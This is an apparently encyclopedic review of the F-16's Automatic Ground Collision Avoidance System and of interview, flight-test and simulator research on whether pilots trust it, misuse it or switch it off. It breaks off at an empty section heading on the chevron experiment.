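# Field studies of automated safety systems after deployment: testing what was predicted about pilots' trust

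## How an aircraft takes control from its pilot to avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software that flies a fighter aircraft away from the ground at the last moment and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it over about thirty years, and the Air Force began fielding it on the F-16 in 2014. Most cockpit safety equipment only warns the pilot, but Auto-GCAS is a control-taking system, which means it briefly overrides the pilot's commands.

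Fighter pilots value being in control, so they might not have accepted a system that could take it from them. Before the system entered service, researchers interviewed the test pilots and engineers who had worked on it, then predicted how squadron pilots would respond. They predicted that trust would probably grow with experience, but that some pilots might switch the system off and others might fly lower and more aggressively because they had it. Only data from real operations can show which predictions came true, and those data are hard to interpret without knowing when the system acts and what researchers mean by "trust".

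### Crashes in working aircraft

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. A US Air Force Accident Investigation Board described a crash in the Middle East in which an F-16 pilot, returning to base after a combat mission, unintentionally descended from 3,000 feet above sea level to the ground at 1,680 feet. The descent lasted 32 seconds. The pilot was manoeuvring the aircraft during that time, but did not try to stop the descent until the final second, when an abrupt pull came too late.

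Published figures on how often such crashes happen differ because they count different things. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes to them 25% of the US Air Force fighters of all types destroyed over the previous forty years. For the F-16, the usual figures are 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) gives both without saying what period they cover. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* repeats them and credits Air Force statistics, also without dates. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such F-16 mishaps between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is between two and three mishaps a year, and at least ten of the 34 killed nobody.

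The closeness of 25% and 26% is no reason to treat them as one finding. The 75% figure is striking, but it is a poor baseline for judging whether the system worked because it is undated and can't be matched to a later period, so Fabara's count is more useful.

The Air Force tried warning pilots long before it tried having the aircraft take control, but the warnings disappointed. Griffin and colleagues explain that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often comes when the pilot already has the situation under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. Pilots missed other warnings because they were overloaded, fixated on a target, disoriented or unconscious. More training did not help either, and neither total nor recent flying experience affected the crash rate.

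Niedober, Ho and colleagues argue in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a warning early enough for the pilot to react will always be a nuisance. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, but pilots regard any intervention as premature if it comes more than about 1.5 seconds before the last point at which a hard pull would still clear the ground. The only solution is to automate the recovery, so that it doesn't depend on the pilot's reaction time.

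### From terrain map to recovery

The software first takes the aircraft's position from the navigation system and finds that point on a stored digital map of the terrain's elevation. It can then look up the height of the ground several miles away in any direction.

Next, as Griffin and colleagues describe it, the software predicts an escape path, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, with the pilot weighing five times as much as normal. This is different from the path the aircraft would follow if the pilot carried on as before. The software repeats the escape prediction continually from the aircraft's current condition. The system does not step in as long as the escape path would clear the ground, however steep the dive, so a pilot can still dive at a target on a bombing range.

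Meanwhile, another routine reduces the map to a form that the software can compare with that path. It keeps only the terrain inside a scan area, usually a fan that widens ahead of the nose. When the aircraft turns, the fan bends the same way. In a steep dive, the area becomes an octagon because the aircraft might come out of the dive heading in any direction. The routine divides the area into strips across the flight path and joins the highest points of the strips into a two-dimensional profile of the ground ahead. This method errs on the side of caution because it treats a peak near the edge of the fan as if it were directly in front.

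The software then compares the escape path with the terrain profile. If the two touch at any point, it requests a recovery, which engineers call a fly-up. Because maps, sensors and predictions contain errors, the designers added a buffer that starts the recovery slightly before the theoretical last moment.

The flight control computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, cancelling the pilot's stick movements if necessary. It keeps pulling up until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. Some of the components have no backup, so separate monitors check that they are working and determine whether a recovery would be safe.

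In May 2016, a student pilot on a training flight with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the F-16 fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, called for the student to recover. The student told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, about waking to that call, seeing the ground coming up fast and starting to pull up. By then Auto-GCAS had begun to roll the aircraft upright. The instructor could not tell from outside whether the student or the software had flown the recovery, and they found out only after landing, from the recording of the student's display. Anyone who studies such events has the same difficulty telling who or what flew the recovery, and is usually much further removed from the flight than the instructor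 was.

### What the pilot can do, and what the pilot sees

Auto-GCAS runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot. On most flights it does nothing noticeable. The pilot can still control it in three ways.

Fabara reports that the pilot can override the system and end a recovery at any time, so a conscious pilot can always take back the controls. Switching the system off beforehand is different because it also removes the protection from a pilot who later passes out. Koltai, Ho and colleagues are referring to this kind of disengagement when they warn, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that operational pilots might reject the system.

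The pilot can also start an automatic recovery by hand, using the Pilot Activated Recovery System fitted alongside Auto-GCAS. It is meant for pilots who realise that they no longer know which way is up. In *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Jedick, a flight surgeon, recalls a demonstration flight in which the aircraft rolled inverted at about 20,000 feet and entered a 30-degree dive. The pilot pressed a button and the computer took over at once. The U.S. Air Force's *F-16--Operations Procedures* (2020) instructed units to report both automatic and hand-triggered events, so in principle each leaves a record.

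When the software detects a possible collision, two arrowheads called chevrons appear on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot's eyes. They start at the left and right, pointing at each other, then move inward as the danger grows and meet when the recovery begins. A pilot who watches them close can pull up before the system does. Test pilots argued over whether the chevrons should be on by default, because a pilot could also use them to judge how low it is possible to go.

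### Three principles in order of priority

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements from which the engineers derived all the others. Shapiro spells out what each demands:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not impede** (some documents say "do not interfere"). The pilot must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation without interruption.
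3. **Avoid collisions.** The system must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to keep it from hitting the ground.

Preventing a collision ranks last among the system's requirements. When two requirements conflict, the higher one takes priority, so the system goes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. The designers preferred a system that missed some crashes to one that interrupted pilots at work, so Doby forecast that the system would eliminate 90% of these F-16 mishaps rather than all of them.

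This ranking makes sense because pilots will leave a system switched off much of the time if it annoys them, even if it catches every possible crash. Niedober and colleagues count the ranking among the main reasons to expect that pilots would trust Auto-GCAS. That expectation is about people, so engineering can't establish whether it is correct.

### Thirty years from research aircraft to squadron

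Most of the dates come from a history by Niedober and colleagues. Work began in 1984 on a research F-16, and for years the system's purpose was to protect the aircraft while engineers tested an automated attack system. The early version relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it and cannot detect a hillside ahead. Between 1990 and 1992 the team added the digital terrain map. Sweden joined in 1997, the year of the flight tests on when pilots find a recovery premature. A version covering the aircraft's full range of flight conditions flew in 1998.

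The next obstacle was cost, because fitting the system to the fleet required new hardware that, according to Griffin and colleagues, was prohibitively expensive at the time. The Air Force's upgrades to its F-16s between 2000 and 2005 happened to remove that obstacle. In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their mishaps, and the Air Force asked Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review the case for Auto-GCAS.

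Mapes found that the earlier analysis listed crashes without the flying hours needed to calculate crash rates. According to Shapiro, once Mapes had obtained the hours, it was clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. The resulting business case, completed in 2005–06, also found that years of added warning systems had not changed the crash rate.

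Development resumed in 2007. Flight testing of the production version ran from autumn 2011 to summer 2014. Doby gives autumn 2014 as the start of fielding, but Thuloweit dates the first installations to 2013. For the F-35, Lockheed Martin completed flight testing in 2018 and planned to begin fielding in June 2019.

Older F-16s could not receive Auto-GCAS at first because their flight control computers were analogue and had no software to modify. Engineers designed a hybrid computer with digital cards in its spare slots, and Lockheed Martin expected the first of these older aircraft to receive the system in 2020. The Air Force therefore flew some F-16s with Auto-GCAS and some without it for several years. The F-16s without it are the closest thing to a comparison group in the fleet, although nobody planned this as an experiment and the two groups differ in more than the software.

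### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Researchers distinguish between trusting a system and leaving it on, though in ordinary speech a pilot who leaves it on "trusts" it. The predictions about Auto-GCAS make little sense without this distinction.

Koltai and colleagues treat trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what someone or something else does. Lee and See, in their 2004 research review *Trust in automation*, call it an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Both definitions place trust in the pilot's mind, which matters more for a study of pilots than the theoretical difference between them. Researchers therefore learn about trust by asking pilots, whereas they learn about reliance, which is what pilots actually do with the system, by watching or recording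 them.

Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust with behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find engaging it too much trouble. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour independently of trust.

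Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Points above the line are overtrust and points below it are distrust. Lee and See also note that a person can trust one function of a system and not another. With Auto-GCAS, a pilot may feel sure that the system will pull up before the aircraft hits a mountain, but much less sure that it will not intervene during a low attack run. A survey with a single trust score would average these two opinions and hide the difference between them.

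The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, which both of the early Auto-GCAS studies cite. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would help. Niedober and colleagues also count as misuse any use for a purpose the designers did not intend. By their definition, a pilot who flies lower because Auto-GCAS is there is misusing it, even if no harm ever results.

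Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which they blame on designers forgetting how rare the real danger is. Suppose one flight in 100,000 is about to hit the ground, and a system activates needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would then experience a hundred needless activations for each one that saved an aircraft. These numbers are invented, but the danger really is rare, and a system that appears very accurate could still seem a nuisance to pilots.

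Reliance on Auto-GCAS is also harder to observe than reliance on most automation. Pilots have to engage an autopilot to rely on it, whereas Auto-GCAS stays on unless they switch it off. A pilot who trusts it completely and one who thinks it worthless may therefore fly identical missions with identical settings. Any difference would appear in whether the pilot switches it off, cuts recoveries short, flies closer to the ground than before, or waits a little longer to pull up.

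A hypothetical pilot joins a squadron whose aircraft carry the system. She has heard that it pulls up at the wrong moment, and she doesn't believe it would save her. She leaves it on anyway, because her squadron expects it and she has other things to think about. A questionnaire would show very low trust, while the aircraft's recorder would show complete reliance. A year later the system saves a friend of hers, and she comes to trust it. But she now switches it off before each run on one practice range, because a ridge there once triggered a recovery during an attack. The questionnaire would now show high trust, while the recorder would show disuse. A researcher with only one of these measures would misjudge her both times, in opposite directions.

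### Why test pilots cannot answer for squadron pilots

The early studies covered 15 test pilots (Koltai and colleagues) and 15 engineers (Niedober and colleagues), because hardly anyone else was available to ask before 2014.

These test pilots had experience with the system that squadron pilots will never get. All of them had flown with it, with a median of two and a half years' experience, and flight testing involves deliberately flying an aircraft toward the ground to test the system. With two or three such crashes a year across the whole F-16 fleet, most squadron pilots will never need a recovery in their careers. They have to form their opinions from briefings, talk in the squadron, and perhaps an activation that annoyed them. The instructor in the Arizona incident told Thuloweit that pilots in the squadron were briefed on what Auto-GCAS does, and admitted having given little thought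 to the software and its testing before visiting the people who did the work.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that involvement in the project may have made their test pilots too favourable towards the system. But the pilots also said they were trained to withhold trust until a system had earned it. If squadron pilots lack this habit, they may trust the system more than the test pilots did, and the early interviews would understate the risk of misuse. The interviews could therefore be biased in either direction, and the bias can't be corrected for without knowing which.

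Operational pilots also have different goals from test pilots, who fly to find out what the system does. Operational pilots fly to hit a target or win a practice fight, and will be tempted to use whatever gives them an advantage. A test pilot who says that others might fly lower with Auto-GCAS is making an informed guess about pilots under pressures that the test pilot does not currently face. Both research teams recognised this and asked for a field study of operational pilots once the system was in service.

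## What test pilots and engineers predicted before the system was fielded

In 2012 the Auto-GCAS project's test pilot told Fabara that the rate of controlled flight into terrain would drop "to nearly zero" once the whole fleet had the system. A colleague estimated that it would save 14 aircraft, ten lives and $530 million over the F-16's remaining service life. Both forecasts hold only if pilots leave the system on and keep flying as they did without it.

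Between 2012 and 2014 Nhut Ho, a professor of mechanical engineering at California State University, Northridge, led a team that studied this human side of the problem. The Air Force's basic research office paid for the work, according to Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*. The team planned three case studies, one each of test pilots, engineers and managers. Koltai and colleagues reported on the pilots and Niedober and colleagues on the engineers. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) then reexamined the pilots' interviews to identify what had led them to trust the system, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, published in the magazine *Ergonomics in Design* in January 2016.

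### Getting access to test pilots

Test pilots are few, busy and close-knit, and hardly anyone had studied them as a community. The researchers were outsiders who had 18 months for the study and could not pay participants, and they were asking about a military programme with a sensitive political history.

Koltai and colleagues relied on contacts in the Air Force and NASA, who got them onto four bases (Edwards, Nellis, Shaw and Hill), arranged for them to watch test missions from the first briefing to the debriefing, and helped recruit participants. The researchers also went to test pilots' conferences, ate with the pilots and socialized with them after work. They learned enough of the jargon to hold a conversation in it, which they believe earned them respect.

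The original plan was a two-hour interview, but no pilot had that much time. Instead, each pilot filled in an online questionnaire at a convenient time, then had a shorter interview based on the answers, which lasted 20 to 60 minutes with two to four interviewers. Lyons and colleagues mention that most of the questionnaire asked what the pilots thought of the engineers and managers, and only part of it concerned the system.

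The 15 test pilots were 14 men and one woman, all white and born in the United States, aged 28 to 65. The 15 engineers were aged 26 to 59. Thirteen of them were flight test engineers, with one to twenty years on the project, and 12 of the 15 also gave interviews.

### The extended case method

The team took its method from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. *The Extended Case Method* describes how a researcher takes part in the daily life of one place, then works outward to the political and economic forces that shape it. Burawoy's own example is the Zambian copper industry, where he took a personnel job in 1968. He wanted to know why the colour bar, the rule that no black person should have authority over a white one, had outlived colonial rule. He saw that when a Zambian took over a white supervisor's job, managers created a new post for the white supervisor, who kept many of the old powers.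 To explain why a nationalist government put up with this, Burawoy had to look beyond the mines, at what the government, the unions and the mining companies each stood to gain.

The researcher starts with a theory and uses the case to find where it fails. Burawoy writes, "We do not look for confirmations but for theory's refutations."

In the Auto-GCAS study, the test pilots' community corresponded to the mine, and the outside forces were the Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin. This is why papers about trust devote so much space to who funded the system and how its supporters promoted it.

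The team combined Burawoy's extended case method with grounded theory, in which researchers gather material first and then draw hypotheses from it. Antoine (2026) compares the two traditions in *De Manchester à Chicago* and points out that they give theory almost opposite roles, since the extended case method starts from theory and grounded theory ends with it. The Auto-GCAS researchers tried to do both by splitting into two groups. One group read the existing research on trust in automation and on the organisations involved, while the other worked on the interviews and questionnaires. The team then coded all the material in NVivo, labelling passages by theme to compare what different people had said on the same subject. Finally, they checked whether the hypotheses from the reading agreed with those from the interviews.

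Lyons and colleagues report that every factor they found in the pilots' accounts was already in the literature on trust. This would be good corroboration if the coders had analyzed the interviews independently of the literature, but Koltai and colleagues coded the literature review and the interviews together, so the reading could easily have influenced what the coders noticed. The agreement is still some evidence, but it did not come from the search for refutations that Burawoy had in mind.

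### Eight predictions

The papers present their results as lessons and best practices, with expectations about squadron pilots scattered among them. Put in a form that data from service could contradict, the expectations come to eight:

1. Pilots will trust the system more as they gain experience of it.
2. Pilots will accept the system if it does not activate before they think it necessary.
3. Pilots will accept a system that acts without asking them first.
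4. Some pilots will fly lower or more aggressively because they have it (misuse).
5. Some pilots will think that only other pilots need it, and may reject it or switch it off (disuse).
6. The chevrons on the head-up display will change how pilots fly.
7. Younger pilots will accept the system more readily than older ones.
8. Rumour and mistaken information will damage trust.

Some of these predictions are much easier to refute than others. The prediction that "some pilots" fly lower is hard to refute because a single reckless pilot would confirm it, however many others were careful. It needs a rate, such as how many pilots change their minimum height and by how much, and the papers don't give one.

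The prediction about experience is also vague, because "experience" could mean flying with the system or having it activate. Koltai and colleagues found that test pilots thought better of the system after it had successfully activated with them on board. Most squadron pilots will never experience an activation, however many hours they fly. If their trust stays flat, it could be because the prediction was wrong or because they never had the relevant experience. A field study would have to count flights and activations separately.

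### What the pilots and engineers said about trust

The researchers gave each pilot a graph like Lee and See's, with a diagonal line where trust matches capability, and asked them to mark their initial and current positions. The eleven who completed it tended to start below the line, trusting the system less than they thought it deserved, and to finish only slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the remaining gap, including the scepticism taught at test pilot school and the serious consequences of trusting too much, but they could not tell which mattered most.

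The engineers' own marks followed much the same pattern. The researchers also asked the engineers where the pilots would fall, and Niedober and colleagues report that these guesses were consistent with what the pilots had drawn. Several engineers were unhappy giving only one answer. Some drew separate points for a pilot before and after flying with the system. One drew a point for the pilot's trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for trust that it would not interfere with the mission.

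The graphs are weaker evidence than they look. The pilots made both marks at the same sitting, so they were recalling a rise in trust that nobody had observed as it happened. They also judged the system's capability themselves, so if a pilot badly overrated the system and trusted it accordingly, the pilot's mark would still have fallen exactly on the diagonal. The exercise could show whether the pilots' trust fitted their beliefs, but it could not detect the kind of overtrust that worried the designers.

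The interviews are more informative about why pilots trusted the system. Lyons and colleagues report that the main reason was that it avoided false alarms. Pilots said that Auto-GCAS does not step in any sooner than they would have pulled up themselves, and they became much more accepting once they stopped worrying about interference. It also helped that they had seen the system work reliably in tests, and that it was designed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. The chevrons let them anticipate what it was about to do, and the recovery was the manoeuvre they had been trained to fly, which helped too. Because the pilots experienced all of these factors in the same aircraft, the order of importance rests on their own account of their reasons.

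The test pilots said that they had trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying it, because they knew the people who built it and thought them competent. Most "strongly agreed" with favourable statements about the engineers and managers. Squadron pilots have never met these engineers, so this source of trust will not carry over to them. The test pilots suggested, as a partial substitute, having another pilot introduce the system, because they themselves would trust a new technology more if it came from a pilot than from a manager or an engineer.

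### Acting without consent

To find out how much independence people would tolerate from automation, the researchers used a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Auto-GCAS fits level 7 fairly well, where the computer does the whole job and then must tell the human what it did.

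The researchers asked pilots and engineers for the highest level at which they would be comfortable, and 64% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers chose level 7. The engineers were also asked to guess what pilots would say, and 46% guessed level 7.

Koltai and colleagues call the pilots' answer surprising at first, because pilots are trained to make life-or-death decisions themselves. Niedober and colleagues treat the engineers' guesses as accurate and as a strong sign that operational pilots will accept the system. That reading is generous, because more than half of the engineers guessed something other than Level 7, the most common guess. Niedober and colleagues also give the pilots' figure as 65%, but nine of the 15 pilots would be 60% and ten would be 67%, so at least one pilot cannot have answered the question.

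A bigger difficulty is that the pilots who said they were comfortable with level 7 had already flown a level 7 system, Auto-GCAS, and liked it. Their approval is little evidence of how a newcomer would feel. The most useful detail here, which Koltai and colleagues mention briefly, is that the participants with the least exposure to the system gave the lowest ratings. Most squadron pilots would begin with less exposure than any of them. Niedober and colleagues concede that pilots who don't know the system may still resist it.

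### How one culture could produce both misuse and disuse

Koltai told the Texas iSchool, a university department, that pilots are "typically very distrustful" of new technologies and of anything that impedes their control. That distrust could lead pilots not to use the system, but the case studies describe a culture that could also lead them to trust it too much.

According to this account, the Air Force picks its best pilots to fly fighters, and combat requires them to feel supremely confident and not very vulnerable. They also compete constantly to improve, and use whatever gives them an edge. The account therefore predicts that some will treat a system that pulls the aircraft up at the last moment as another tool for winning. They will come to believe that it will always save them, and will fly lower or harder than before.

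The same confidence could make a pilot dismiss the system. One interviewee told Koltai and colleagues that no pilot takes off expecting to hit the ground. Nearly every pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in this kind of crash, so they knew the danger. But they tended to talk about the danger, and the benefit of Auto-GCAS, as things that affected the fighter community, without including themselves. A pilot who thinks that way has little reason to tolerate a system that might interfere.

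The direct evidence for misuse is that three of the 15 pilots commented that Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly. Two of the three had known the system for a long time and had been able to watch other pilots' flying change. One pilot admitted to flying lower "more comfortably" with it. Three out of 15 is not a reliable estimate of how many pilots held this view, because the comments came up in an interview or a questionnaire, and pilots who made no such comment did not necessarily disagree.

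Two versions of the paper also differ in their wording here. In the earlier one, Koltai and colleagues write that the three pilots expected a change in "the way they fly", which is an admission about themselves. In the revision, this became "the way pilots fly", which could be a guess about other people and is therefore much weaker evidence. The passage on disuse changed in a similar way. In the earlier version, a number of pilots said that they would not need the system themselves. In the revision, they praised it for their colleagues and did not mention their own safety, though that omission might mean very little in a conversation of under an hour.

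The cultural account is plausible, and the interviews support its starting point, but it can explain very different results. If a field study found pilots flying lower or switching the system off, the account could attribute the first to competitive culture and the second to confident culture. A real prediction would specify which pilots will do each, and under what conditions. The two halves of the account also conflict somewhat, because a pilot who is sure of never needing a rescue has no reason to rely on one to fly lower. Perhaps they describe different pilots, or the same pilot before and after seeing the system work.

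The argument about disuse is weakest where it infers pilots' actions from their attitudes. A pilot who thinks Auto-GCAS is pointless can ignore it and still be protected. That pilot would have a reason to turn it off only if it were annoying or raised a specific worry about interference.

Supporters of Auto-GCAS may have made its misuse more likely. Koltai and colleagues heard that combat systems often get money ahead of safety systems, and that some people in the Air Force believed controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak". On that view, a good pilot doesn't crash and doesn't need help. The supporters responded by presenting Auto-GCAS to decision makers and pilots as an improvement in combat as well as in safety. This was a sensible way to win over an organisation that ranks safety second. But the researchers feared that pilots would misuse the system as a combat tool, and a pilot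 who has heard that it improves combat might understandably do so.

### The dispute over the chevrons

The test pilots' argument over the chevrons extended to whether the squadrons' version should have them at all. The two camps followed a division within the profession. Developmental test pilots, who check whether a system does what its designers specified, typically wanted the chevrons off by default. Operational test pilots, who check whether it suits the units that will use it, typically wanted them on. (Despite the name, operational test pilots are still test pilots, not squadron pilots.)

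Supporters said the chevrons would keep pilots from being surprised by a recovery and give them the chance to pull up first, so that they avoided the ground and kept control of the aircraft. Opponents worried that pilots would watch the chevrons close to see exactly how much room was left. Prudent pilots leave a margin when they have to judge the last safe moment themselves, but they might use up that margin if the display shows it to them.

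The two sides agreed about what the chevrons show but disagreed about what squadron pilots would do with the information, and none of them had data on that. It is unclear why they split by profession. Perhaps developmental testers think first of the designers' intention that the system should not change how anyone flies, while operational testers think first of what a pilot at low level would want to see.

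Lyons and colleagues count the chevrons among the reasons that test pilots trusted the system, but also warn that fighter pilots could use them to take greater risks. Koltai and colleagues go further in one place and call the chevrons a potential root cause of future misuse, which is a strong claim to base on a disagreement between interviewees. They also suggest that operational pilots may not need the chevrons if test pilots have already used them to calibrate their own trust. It is hard to see why, since each pilot has to calibrate their own trust, and test pilots can pass theirs on to squadron pilots only through the system's reputation. Their better proposal is a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to some pilots and not to others and compare how low they fly.

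### Age, rumour and nationality

Pilots often told the researchers that acceptance depended on generation. They contrasted older colleagues who fly "by the seat of your pants" with a "Nintendo" generation that grew up with automation. At the test pilots' symposia, the researchers heard older pilots insist that automation cannot replace the pilot. Some interviewees expected the oldest pilots, including administrators who now made decisions about Auto-GCAS, to be the slowest to trust it.

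This is a stereotype that pilots hold about one another, but it may still be true. A survey about a different proposal gives it some support. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, asked 125 current, former and trainee commercial pilots about flying airliners with only one pilot in the cockpit for part or all of the flight. About 81% rejected the idea. Acceptance fell with age, though the correlation was weak (−0.21), and flight experience made no detectable difference. However, losing a colleague is very different from having software pull up for a few seconds. Kranich and colleagues, like the Auto-GCAS team a decade earlier, were also collecting opinions about a change that had not yet happened.

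The prediction about rumour has more evidence behind it, because the researchers heard the rumours themselves. They heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, apparently prompted by crashes of aircraft that did not have it. They also met pilots who sincerely believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else. Koltai and colleagues blame the military's love of acronyms, the similar names of different systems, thirty years of development and possibly the system's opponents. Squadron pilots depend on hearsay more than test pilots do, so rumours could affect them more. Rumours might also increase trust, since a dramatic story about a rescue can spread as fast as one about a failure.

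Some pilots in the test community misremembered what they had flown, so some squadron pilots will too. A survey that doesn't check respondents' answers against the aircraft they actually flew will record opinions about the wrong system.

The remarks about national culture have weaker support. A few American pilots with international experience said that pilots from non-Western or Soviet countries, who follow orders from ground controllers, might comply with Auto-GCAS more readily, and that East Asian pilots might rely on it heavily because their cultures value hierarchy. Koltai and colleagues had hoped to include foreign pilots who knew the system but could not recruit any, so these remarks are speculation by Americans about pilots who were not interviewed. The researchers call them evidence at one point and a hypothesis at another, but even "hypothesis" overstates their support.

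### Why the researchers wanted a field study

Besides the possible bias in their participants, Koltai and colleagues admit that interviews and observation cannot establish causes. A pilot who says that reliable performance led to trust is reporting a belief about the change, and the real cause may have been something else that happened over the same years.

The bias may also extend beyond the participants. The biographical notes to the *Ergonomics in Design* article show that two of its authors worked on collision avoidance. Mark Skoog led NASA's work on automatic systems at its Armstrong centre and a Defense Department group on collision avoidance. Artemio Cacanindin was chief engineer of the Edwards unit that tested Auto-GCAS on the F-16. Both also co-wrote the two case studies. The team probably would not have got onto the bases without people like them, and nothing suggests that they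 suppressed bad news; the papers openly report the fears about misuse. Still, test pilots may have been more polite about Auto-GCAS to researchers who had its engineers' support.

What pilots say about trust, even candidly, may not predict what they do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. The type of task and the workload predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their stated trust in this particular automation did. A sample of 17 could miss a modest link, and switching on an aid for a routine task is not much like choosing not to switch off a ground collision system. Still, the predictions about flying lower and switching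 the system off concern behaviour, so the finding is a reason not to settle them with a questionnaire.

Both teams wanted the field study to follow pilots from the start of deployment until their opinions settled. Lachance reports that by May 2015 the Air Force Research Laboratory had begun a four-year study and sent out a large survey. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) presents the first year's results from interviews with F-16 pilots.

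## Flight tests and simulator experiments on pilots' reactions

Experiments can test causes that interviews leave uncertain, because researchers change one thing and watch what pilots do. The engineers who developed Auto-GCAS tested pilots' behaviour about fifteen years before anyone interviewed the test pilots, and much of the system's design is based on the result.

### The flight test behind the 1.5-second limit

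The engineers wanted to know how early an automatic recovery could begin before a pilot would call it a nuisance. According to Niedober and colleagues, the engineers had pilots fly at terrain in a range of conditions and pull up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. Each pilot then rated how anxious they had been when they pulled up. The rating was a check on the timing, since a pilot can misjudge a dive and pull up sooner or later than intended, and high anxiety presumably meant the pilot had waited too long.

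The engineers measured the margin as the number of seconds left until the last moment when a hard recovery would just clear the ground. Earlier work had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because the same height leaves less time when the aircraft is descending faster. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descending at 200 feet per second loses 300 feet, and one descending at 800 feet per second loses 1,200.

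The pilots wanted a recovery to be timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle pull-up has to start earlier, so it would seem premature to a pilot who knows that the aircraft can pull up harder. Pilots would accept an aggressive recovery that began up to about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Niedober and colleagues argue that this limit is the same for all aircraft, because differences in handling already affect when the last possible moment comes.

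The engineers called these 1.5 seconds the "nuisance budget", the most by which the software's safety buffer can make a recovery start early. Koltai and colleagues instead describe the figure as the time at which the system acts. The difference matters when judging whether an activation was a nuisance. If 1.5 seconds is the limit, a recovery that starts that early is only just acceptable, and a typical one should start later.

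This flight-test evidence about pilots is better than anything in the interviews because it records what they did in real aircraft. But the pilots knew that the ground was coming and had little else to attend to. A pilot on a low attack run might be willing to fly closer to the ground, and would then find a recovery at 1.5 seconds too early. Niedober and colleagues do not report how many pilots took part or how much their limits varied, so it is hard to know how many pilots the 1.5-second figure suits.

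Engineers still use the criterion. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive", and turns this into two requirements. The command must be as strong as the aircraft's limits allow, and the lowest point of the path must just reach a preset buffer above the ground. A designer can check both on a computer. But the original limit was a finding about pilots, and these requirements concern only the flight path, so a recovery could satisfy them and still annoy the pilot.

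### Why a warning cannot meet the same limit

Niedober and colleagues' argument that a useful ground warning is always a nuisance depends on this 1.5-second limit. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery, so to be in time the warning must sound at least half a second earlier than the limit allows. In practice the gap would be wider, because the warning system needs a margin for its own errors and a disoriented pilot takes longer to react. Automating the recovery removes the 2 seconds of reaction time and leaves the whole 1.5 seconds to cover errors.

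The arithmetic is right, but the argument relies on when pilots chose to pull up in the flight test, which may not be when they would start to resent a warning tone. Having the aircraft take over 2 seconds early is much more intrusive than hearing a warning 2 seconds early, and pilots might tolerate the warning. To establish that they wouldn't, the engineers would have had to play warnings at different times and ask the pilots about them.

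Still, the conclusion fits Griffin and colleagues' report that pilots learn to ignore ground warnings. The case for automation doesn't depend on this conclusion, because no warning can help an unconscious pilot.

Pilots may also hear a warning in time and disagree with it. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, studied this in simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where two aircraft can come dangerously close. Pilots agreed with the automatic alerts significantly more often when there was "consonance" between the alerting system and the cockpit display, meaning roughly that what pilots saw supported what the alert told them to do. Pritchett and Hansman point out that a pilot who does not follow the command changes how the whole system behaves, so it may perform worse than its designers expected. Designers who assume that every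 pilot obeys a warning will overestimate how many crashes it will prevent.

Auto-GCAS can start a recovery without the pilot's agreement, but a pilot who disagrees can override it. The result supports using the chevrons, which show the pilot that a recovery is coming and so make it easier to accept.

### The chevron experiment

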